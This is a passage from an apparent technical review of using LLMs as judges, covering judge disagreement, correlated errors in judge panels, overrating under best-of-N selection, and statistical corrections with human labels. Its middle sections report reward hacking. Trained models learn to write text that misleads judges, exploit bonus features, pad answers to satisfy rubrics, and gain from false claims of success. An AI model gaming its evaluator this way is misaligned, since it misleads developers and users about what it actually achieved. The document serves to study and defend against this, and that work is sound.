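The high agreement on attributes is based only on the comparisons, about a quarter of the total, in which both judges made a clear choice and kept it when the order changed. When Cao and colleagues treated "no clear choice" as a third answer, chance-corrected agreement was lower for attributes (0.43) than for winners (0.49). Agreement was also much weaker on some of the most important attributes. For example, when two judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate.

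For goal inference, the result suggests that an evaluator should set priorities in advance. Two judges may agree that "light lemon drizzle cake with berries" is more specific and that "cake with no nuts" is safer, and still choose different winners. A rubric that lists specificity and safety won't settle this unless it also includes a rule that omitting an allergy outweighs everything else. Cao and colleagues showed that an evaluator can adjust priorities without changing the model. Fitting new weights to reference labels raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%.

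In Purwar and Choudhary's results, the judges disagreed more sharply about whether an agent's clarifying questions were necessary, an issue closer to goal inference. The table shows the share of these questions that each judge rated as necessary in the retail tasks.

| What the agent was told about the user | GPT-4.1 as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 47% |
| A fixed description | 70% | 43% |
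| A description inferred from the conversation | 97% | 25% |

GPT-4.1 judged that the inferred description made the agent's questions much better targeted, but GPT-5 judged that it made them worse. A developer deciding whether Zoe's assistant should ask about allergies could reach opposite conclusions depending on the judge. The paper has no human labels for these questions, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

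### Panels that share mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce these problems, but only if the judges don't all make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, and still 20% of the time when their mistakes are always the same.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent judges are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard for each of 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli calculated how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated and converted the average, $\bar\phi$, into an effective number of independent votes:

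$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although an evaluator would need human labels to identify that member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

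Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The result also held for a set of general chat comparisons, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

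Some of this correlation comes from items that are ambiguous for everyone, and an answer that differs from the human majority isn't always unreasonable. However, Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Groups of ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models' answers. This comparison somewhat favours people, because answers were scored against the majority view of the same people. Human raters also lose independence if they see a judge's verdict first, since it can anchor them.

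None of these studies measured shared errors on goal inference, but there is good reason to expect them. If the judges have all learned that cakes should rise, they could unanimously reject Zoe's flat cake. The three models that score AIDA's conversations would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes if their errors were as strongly correlated as those in Kohli's panel. A panel is more useful against biases that its members don't share. For example, a GPT judge's preference for GPT answers carries less weight when judges from other families also vote. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

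*JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of judges is likely to accept the same false claim and sends those cases to be checked against evidence. For goal inference, that evidence could be the user's words, the contents of the cart or an answer from the user. Another judge reading the same transcript would be more likely to repeat the panel's mistake.

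## What happens when systems are trained or chosen on judge scores

Developers also use judge scores to keep the highest-scoring of several answers, choose between prompts or train a model to score higher. All of these uses favour outputs that the judge overrates, so a judge that measures a finished system fairly well can become misleading once developers optimize for its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out that research on automated prompt writing largely assumes that the scores can be trusted.

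### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose an assistant drafts 16 carts for Zoe and a judge picks the best one. Let each cart's score be its true quality plus an independent error, $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so

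$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] = 1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.5, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] \approx 1.25.$$

Quality and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The judge's error averages zero across all 16 carts, but the judge overrates the winner by 1.25. The winner is still better than a random cart, which has an average quality of 0, but a perfect judge would have found one with a quality of 1.77.

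With 1,000 carts, the winner's score rises to 4.6 and its quality to 2.3. More selection always helps in this model, but that depends on the judge not making occasional very large errors. Suppose 1 cart in 100 also contains something that makes the judge add 10 points, such as a persuasive note. About ten of the 1,000 carts will have this, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's quality then averages only about 1.1, because it was effectively chosen from about ten carts. A validation sample of 100 would contain about one such cart, which would be easy to dismiss as an oddity.

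The judge's scores in the original example correlate with true quality at 0.71, which would look good in a validation study. But a respectable correlation may not help much with selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, but picking the top-scoring answer captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

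Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, because every system answered some prompts well and others poorly. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also gave two answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg asked it to compare answers directly, in a test with two answers per prompt, the captured share rose from 21% to 61%. Some deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures. Similarly, a judge could recognize that carts for vague requests tend to be worse without knowing which of Zoe's 16 carts suits her.

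### Training towards GPT-4's ratings

Social role-play provided an early demonstration of the problem in training. SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou, Hao Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, has two language models play characters with private goals. Sam, for example, has to persuade Mia to join a weekend trip that she has already declined. GPT-4 or human raters score each character on seven qualities, including how far it achieved its goal, which is rated from 0 to 10.

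*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's goal scores to train Mistral 7B, a small open model. The researchers first trained the model to imitate highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4. They then had it talk to itself and trained it on the 20% of these conversations that GPT-4 rated highest for each task. They tested each agent in 28 conversations with GPT-3.5, based on 14 hard scenarios.

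| Agent | GPT-4's goal score | Human goal score | Overrating | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own conversations only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 rated the fully trained model almost as highly as itself, but human raters put the model about a point behind GPT-4. Training probably helped, since the model's score from human raters rose by 1.40 points, but its score from GPT-4 rose by 2.46. A preference for its own style doesn't fully explain this difference, because GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by only 0.64.

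With 28 conversations per agent, the individual comparisons are weak evidence. The human scores for GPT-4 and the fully trained model don't differ significantly (p = 0.213), and the drop in correlation from 0.76 to 0.58 could be due to chance. Overrating grew from 0.36 to 1.27 to 1.42 as training progressed, which is more persuasive.

People also gave GPT-3.5 a goal score of 5.55 when it talked to the fully trained model, compared with 3.64 when it talked to GPT-4. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained model reached agreement more often. It may have done so partly by conceding, in which case GPT-4, as the judge, could have wrongly scored a friendly ending as success. The characters know their own goals, so the scores measure persuasion and negotiation more than goal inference. But an assistant that learned to please its judge in this way would be just as hard to detect.

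### When goal tracking supplies the reward

Mehri and colleagues used UGST, their procedure for tracking each part of a simulated user's goal, both to train simulated users and to test them. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the current status of every part of the goal before each message and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the resulting conversations.

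The last stage was reinforcement learning. Each small model wrote eight versions of its next message, and training made the higher-scoring versions more likely. The reward for a message $u$ was

$$R(u) = 0.5\sum_{j=1}^{5} I_j(u),$$

where $I_j(u)$ is 1 if the message satisfies the condition for one of the five kinds of component, such as following the user's rules of behaviour, and 0 otherwise.

The largest reported gain, 14.1 points, is for Qwen on the harder booking tasks. Its average score rose from 61.3% with only a prompt to 75.4%. Imitation accounts for 11.0 of those points and reinforcement learning for 3.1. Across both models and all three test sets, reinforcement learning added between 1.8 and 6.3 points. Qwen's average also conceals some losses:

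| Component | Prompt only | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile fact | 54.7% | 60.3% | 51.8% |
| Rule of behaviour | 18.0% | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Task objective | 78.4% | 88.0% | 98.3% |
| Requirement | 81.9% | 91.1% | 98.8% |
| Preference | 73.5% | 83.1% | 93.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores for objectives, requirements and preferences, which one good message can secure permanently, but lowered them for profile facts and rules, which one bad message can ruin. A simulated user could produce this pattern by stating all its requests at once, even when its rules require it to reveal little. Llama's scores for profile facts and rules instead rose slightly during reinforcement learning, but its profile score ended at 59.0%, well below the 73.6% it achieved with prompting alone.

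The paper names Qwen2.5 72B as the test judge but doesn't name the model that supplied the reward. It was probably the same one, since the paper lists the cost of tracking with Qwen2.5 72B as a limitation of the whole framework. It also doesn't say whether the 30 conversations that people checked included any from trained simulators.

Training therefore made the simulators better at satisfying UGST, even on airline tasks they weren't trained on, but the gains don't show how much of the improvement people would recognize. The similarity between the user's messages and the written goal, which is measured without a judge, stayed at 0.827 for Qwen and rose from 0.819 to 0.836 for Llama, but this measure is too crude to answer that question. A better test would have people track the goals in conversations from before and after reinforcement learning, and check whether the judge agreed with them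 equally often on both.

### Higher scores for worse answers

The effects of training on a judge's reward are easier to see in arithmetic, because each problem has a known answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school-level word problems, using rewards from a judge that was given the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on 200 new problems after 150 training steps.

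| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| The correct answers | no judge | 33% → 32% |

The last row is a control in which the reward came from the correct answers. The smallest model didn't measurably improve even then, so the judges explain its decline but not its lack of progress. A model three times larger gained 5.4 points with this reward, while no judge raised its average accuracy by more than about 4 points at any checkpoint. The judges sometimes accepted simple mistakes, as in one solution where every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

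These models are tiny, and strong current models rarely make such mistakes, but a similar pattern appears with larger models on open-ended questions. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, score answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

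The size of the gap between the judges' scores means little, because Sonnet may be stricter, but a fixed difference in strictness couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. To counter the problem, the researchers left out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time. This raised the average score Sonnet gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57% on science questions and from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% on medical ones. Stopping training when Sonnet's scores peaked would have worked better, since the model trained on the full rubric had reached 67.5% on science, but a developer who saw only GPT-4o-mini's scores wouldn't have known when to stop.

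A stronger training judge can keep the gap small. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then asked a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the rubric criteria that, according to the training judge, the model had newly learned to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and the training judge's scores closely followed the panel's.

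Both judges made the same three kinds of error, all of which could easily occur in goal inference. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, if a criterion required Zoe's assistant to ask about allergies and then leave out nuts, a judge might give full credit just for asking about allergies.

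### Learning to look attentive

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward the wrong behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three-model panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 1.10 points lower for relevance.

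The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, but the rubrics clearly reward adding content more than avoiding mistakes. A rubric can cover most of what an answer should include, but nobody can list every way an answer could go wrong.

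An assistant that infers goals could do the equivalent by showing signs of attention that don't help the user. It might restate Zoe's wishes at every turn, record a long list of plausible goals and ask her to confirm what she has already said. A rubric that rewards acknowledging the user's needs would favour all of this, even if the cart still contained almond extract. None of the experiments here trained an assistant on a score for inferring users' goals, so we don't know how often this would happen.

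Models may pick up such habits quickly in training because the habits often accompany good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score for a harmless-looking feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the trained model exploited the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin sooner when the feature had been more common in successful answers early on. Restating a goal usually goes with understanding it, so it is a likely candidate for the same kind of exploitation.

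A judge's tolerance of false claims of success, which Advani measured, is more dangerous. Suppose Zoe's assistant can't find nut-free flour, and the judge gives 1 for success and 0 for an honest admission of failure. If the judge believes a false claim with probability $q$, claiming success earns $q$ on average and honesty earns nothing, so training favours the false claim however small $q$ is. Subtracting a penalty $c$ whenever the judge catches a false claim removes the incentive only if

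$$q - (1-q)c < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The penalty has to exceed 1, the full value of a success, if the judge accepts half of the false claims, and 9 if it accepts 90% of them. Training can also raise $q$, as the assistant learns which claims the judge accepts, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small.

### A separate judge for testing

The simplest safeguard is to test the system with a judge that wasn't used in its training. This worked for Yang and colleagues, who detected the decline with a second judge. But it removes only the errors that the two judges don't share. Suppose a second judge, with errors as large as the first's, scores the winning cart from the 16. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the second judge's average score is $1.25 + 1.25\rho$. With $\rho = 0.4$, close to the average that Kohli found between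 judges on a different task, the score is 1.75, which overrates the cart by 0.5 instead of 1.25.

Training can also lead models to exploit weaknesses that judges share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models trained on their rewards reached almost the maximum training score, while their scores from the reference judge fell. When the smaller judges reasoned first, the scores from the reference judge rose too, so the training appeared to succeed.

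When the researchers then read the outputs, they found that the trained Llama 3.1 8B had learned to write text that misled judges instead of doing what the user asked. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples, so reading a few dozen would have exposed the problem. The model also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where it scored 89.6% for creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the trick didn't solve the problem.

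A general benchmark can also miss subtler damage. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained with a bonus for self-praise fell from 31.7% to 23.7% on an instruction-following test, but its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. The test judge should therefore score the ability the training was meant to improve. It should also score some outputs without the training rubric, because a new judge using that rubric would have missed the problem the panel found in the medical answers.

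These checks are still needed even if a judge's agreement was measured before training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that a judge's accuracy alone poorly predicts the results of training with it. The paper instead tests a judge by training a model on the judge's rewards and comparing it with models trained on random rewards and models trained on an answer key.

### Human ratings and real outcomes

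Fresh human ratings can avoid the inflation that selection causes in the judge's scores. If the new raters' errors are unrelated to the judge's, the winning cart's average rating will be its true quality of 1.25. This works only if the raters score the trained system's outputs, because ratings collected before training can't reveal habits the system learned later. Ratings that helped to choose the winner are also unsuitable, since they are inflated just as the judge's scores are.

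Raters should see enough outputs from before and after training, in random order and without labels. If the spread of ratings in SOTOPIA-π is typical, detecting a one-point difference between two agents with 80% probability would take roughly 130 conversations per agent, ideally from many more than 14 scenarios. Raters can also be fooled by a show of attentiveness, especially if they read only the transcript, while real users who have to live with the result are harder to impress.

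Outcome checks test the result itself rather than anyone's impression of it. Software can check the ingredients in Zoe's cart against her allergies and reject any cart that contains nuts, however highly the judge rates it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues for fixed rules of this kind in agents that improve themselves. A shop could also record whether customers return items or have to repeat a request.

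Outcome checks also have gaps. An empty cart passes the allergy check, so the shop also has to check that the cart contains what Zoe needs for her cake. Passing both checks still doesn't prove that the assistant understood her goal. If developers add an outcome check to the reward, the assistant will learn to pass that too, so they need to keep at least one other check out of training.

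## Correcting judge scores with human labels

A judge that makes systematic mistakes can still be useful if the evaluator knows how often it makes each kind. People label a sample of cases, and the evaluator uses the differences between their labels and the judge's verdicts to adjust the score for the rest. This can remove a large bias, but it saves fewer human labels than one might hope.

### From the judged rate to the true rate

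Suppose an assistant understands the user's goal in a share $\theta$ of conversations. The judge correctly passes a share $q_1$ of these (its sensitivity) and correctly fails a share $q_0$ of the others (its specificity). Its pass rate $p$ combines the successes it passes and the failures it lets through:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

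Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It can reverse a ranking:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged pass rate | 80% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 60% | 90% |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.40/0.55 = 72.7% | 0.64/0.85 = 75.3% |

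The judge misses 40% of A's failures but only 10% of B's, perhaps because A claims success more confidently. As a result, the judge scores A 6 points higher than B, even though A is the worse assistant.

The corrected figures are only as accurate as the error rates used to compute them. If A's specificity were 65% instead of 60%, its corrected rate would be 75.0%, almost equal to B's. An evaluator who estimated specificity from a few dozen failures couldn't distinguish 60% from 65%.

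Lee and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty, the cases the judge scored and the cases people labelled. With $n$ judged cases, $m_1$ labelled successes and $m_0$ labelled failures, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}.$$

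The denominator is the main reason the corrected rate is imprecise. For the judge in the invented table of 100 conversations, sensitivity is 0.905 and specificity is 0.5, so the variance is divided by 0.16, which makes it about six times larger. Even with unlimited judged cases, the corrected rate of 74% has a standard error of 8.8 percentage points. The rater's 100 labels alone give the same rate with a standard error of 4.4 points.

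### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels more efficiently. The evaluator averages the judge's verdicts over all the cases, then adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 83% of 10,000 further conversations with the same assistant. On the labelled 100, the rater passed 74% and the judge 80%, a difference of −6 points, so the estimated pass rate is 77%.

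With so many unlabelled cases, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences on the labelled ones. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the difference is +1 in 7 of the 100 conversations, −1 in 13 and 0 in 80. Writing $H$ for the human label and $J$ for the judge's verdict,

$$\mathrm{Var}(H-J) = 0.20 - (-0.06)^2 = 0.1964, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(H) = 0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.1924.$$

The differences vary slightly more than the labels, so plain PPI does not improve on using the human labels alone. This judge is too inaccurate for the evaluator to give its verdicts full weight.

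A refined version gives them a weight $\lambda$. It starts from the human average and adjusts it according to how the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled cases differs from its rate on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar J_{\text{labelled}}).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. With plentiful unlabelled cases and $n$ labels, the variance is

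$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,J) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(J)}{n},$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(H,J)/\mathrm{Var}(J)$. Here the covariance is $0.67 - 0.74 \times 0.80 = 0.078$ and the judge's variance is $0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.16$, so the best weight is 0.4875. There is a simple way to see where this number comes from. The rater passed 83.75% of the conversations that the judge passed and 35% of those that it failed, and the gap between these is 48.75 points.

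At this weight, the variance per label falls to $0.1924 - 0.078^2/0.16 = 0.1544$. Since $0.1924/0.1544 \approx 1.25$, using the judge reduces the variance of the estimate as much as collecting about 25% more labels would. The estimate for the 10,000 conversations becomes $74 + 0.4875 \times 3 \approx 75.5\%$.

| Method, with 100 labels and plentiful judge verdicts | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
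|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.4 | 100 |
| Pass-rate correction | 8.8 | 25 |
| Plain PPI | 4.4 | 98 |
| Best-weighted PPI | 3.9 | 125 |

With only 900 unlabelled conversations, the last figure drops to about 122. That figure also depends on the evaluator knowing the best weight, which in practice they must estimate from the same labels.

The order in the table holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even plain PPI has a smaller variance than the pass-rate correction if the labelled cases are a random sample.

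### How many labels a judge can save

The 25% follows from the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Best-weighted PPI multiplies the variance of the human average by $1-\rho^2$, so the labels are worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.44 and the factor is 1.25. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method does better with yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen labels, unless it also uses information about the individual cases.

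They then show that the factor is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 90 of 100 conversations. A judge that catches all 10 failures but also fails 10 of the successes has 90% agreement and a $\rho^2$ of 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that passes every conversation also has 90% agreement but saves no labels.

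In tests with exam questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues rarely found factors above 2. With yes-or-no verdicts, such factors appeared only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

The limit of 2 doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. With a simulated shopper like Zoe, a judge that has her profile can look up the nut allergy that her assistant has to discover, so the savings in human labels could be large. With a real shopper, the judge has to infer the goal from the same conversation as the assistant, and a factor of 2 seems a sensible upper limit for planning.

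The same threshold applies to the pass-rate correction on a single system. With randomly chosen labels and plentiful verdicts, the correction beats the human labels alone only if $\rho^2$ exceeds 1/2. In the most favourable case, where the system succeeds half the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

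### Which cases people should label

These calculations assume that people label a random sample. That can feel wasteful, since the judge will obviously have got many of the cases right. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes two alternatives: labelling the cases where the model is least confident, and training a second model to predict where the first one is wrong.

Sending doubtful cases to people is a good way to find and fix individual mistakes. But it biases the estimate if the evaluator treats those cases as typical. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 conversations when the true rate is 74%. It is unsure about 200 of them, where it overstates the pass rate by 20 points, and confident about 800, where it overstates it by 2.5. The result depends on who labels what, and on how the evaluator uses the labels:

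| Cases that people label | How the evaluator uses the labels | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | Applies the average difference to all cases | 74% |
| Only doubtful cases | Applies the average difference to all cases | 60% |
| All the doubtful cases | Replaces those verdicts and keeps the rest | 76% |
| 30% of doubtful cases, 5% of others | Applies the unweighted average difference | 67% |
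| 30% of doubtful cases, 5% of others | Weights each difference by 1/probability | 74% |

In the third row, the estimate is still 2 points too high because nobody checked the judge's confident mistakes. Such mistakes are likely in goal inference, where several judges can all wrongly choose the same ordinary goal. People would never see these cases if they reviewed only those on which a panel of judges disagreed.

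The method in the last row keeps the advantage of labelling a larger share of the doubtful cases. Each labelled doubtful case counts as 3.3 conversations, and each of the other labelled cases counts as 20. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a similar scheme, choosing cases in proportion to the judge's predicted error and mixing in some uniform sampling so that every case has some chance of selection. If a whole group has no chance of selection, weighting cannot recover its errors. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single surprising label with a weight of 200 can dominate the result.

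Oversampling failures, unlike oversampling doubtful cases, does no harm to the pass-rate correction if the extra failures are typical of all failures, because the correction estimates sensitivity and specificity separately. Lee and colleagues use a small pilot sample to decide how many failures and passes to collect. Typical failures are hard to find because nobody knows which conversations failed until someone has labelled them. Choosing conversations that look suspicious would bring back the problem of oversampling doubtful cases.

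### When the system, task or judge changes

The main advantage of the pass-rate correction is that an evaluator might be able to reuse it. Suppose the same assistant later succeeds in only 50% of conversations, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay as they were in the table of 100. The judge would pass 70.3%, and the pass-rate correction would bring this back to the true 50%. Plain PPI with the old labels would give 64%, and the weighted version 69%, because both rely on the labelled cases resembling the new ones. Lee and colleagues prefer the pass-rate correction for this reason.

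However, it only works if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they often differ between systems. If an evaluator measured specificity on A and used the same figures for B, B's corrected rate would be 61.8%, and A would appear to lead by 10.9 points. In fact, a shared correction can never reverse a ranking, because it only divides the raw difference by a constant:

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

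If the raw ranking is wrong, the correction makes the wrong lead look bigger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows what each method estimated from the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

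| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Pass-rate correction, shared | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Pass-rate correction, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted PPI, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than guessing) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction apparently used Qwen's figures, since −12.7 divided by 0.382 is about −33. The PPI estimate favored the right model but overstated its lead, and the interval excludes the true value. With a judge this poor, it is sensible to make a weaker claim or collect more human labels.

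Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between systems, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against a shared correction, but a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost level and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with the same judge. He also asks researchers to report which correction they used, how many labels they had and whether they collected the labels separately for each system.

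A change of task can make the correction inaccurate even if the assistant and the judge stay the same. A judge may detect a bag of almonds in Zoe's cart nearly every time but often miss almond extract in a frosting. If the shop starts selling more prepared foods, specificity drops because the failures are harder to detect. One remedy, used in an extension of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is to estimate the error rates separately for different kinds of case. Training on the judge's scores can also change which failures occur, so the evaluator then needs human labels for the trained assistant's conversations.

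A new judge does not require new human labels. The evaluator can run it on the cases that are already labelled and calculate its error rates from scratch. A new version of the same model counts as a new judge, as does the same model with a revised prompt.

### Deciding whether a judge may replace raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge can fully replace human raters on a task. The test needs at least three human raters and roughly 50 to 100 cases.

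The test leaves out each human rater in turn and compares how well that rater and the LLM judge match the remaining raters. Suppose three people and the judge rate 100 inferred goals. When the first rater is left out, the judge matches the other two better on 12 goals, the first rater matches them better on 15, and the two do equally well on 73. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well on 85 goals and the first rater on 88.

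The judge doesn't have to win outright, because it is much cheaper. It gets an allowance $\varepsilon$, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. A t-test then checks whether the judge trails by less than the allowance. In this example, with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the judge trails by 0.03 and the standard error is 0.052, so

$$t = \frac{0.03 - 0.15}{0.052} \approx -2.3,$$

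with a p-value of about 0.01. After repeating this for every rater and adjusting for the number of tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters in this sense. "Beating" a rater can therefore mean doing slightly worse than that person, and the allowance is most generous where the raters are experts.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs passed with at least one prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons on which Zheng and colleagues had reported 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people. This shows that high agreement doesn't guarantee passing the test, but it is weak evidence about current judges because the six LLMs, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are long out of date.

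The original test requires the same people to rate every case, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each case, replaces one with the LLM's and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, the LLM passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 cases were often enough.

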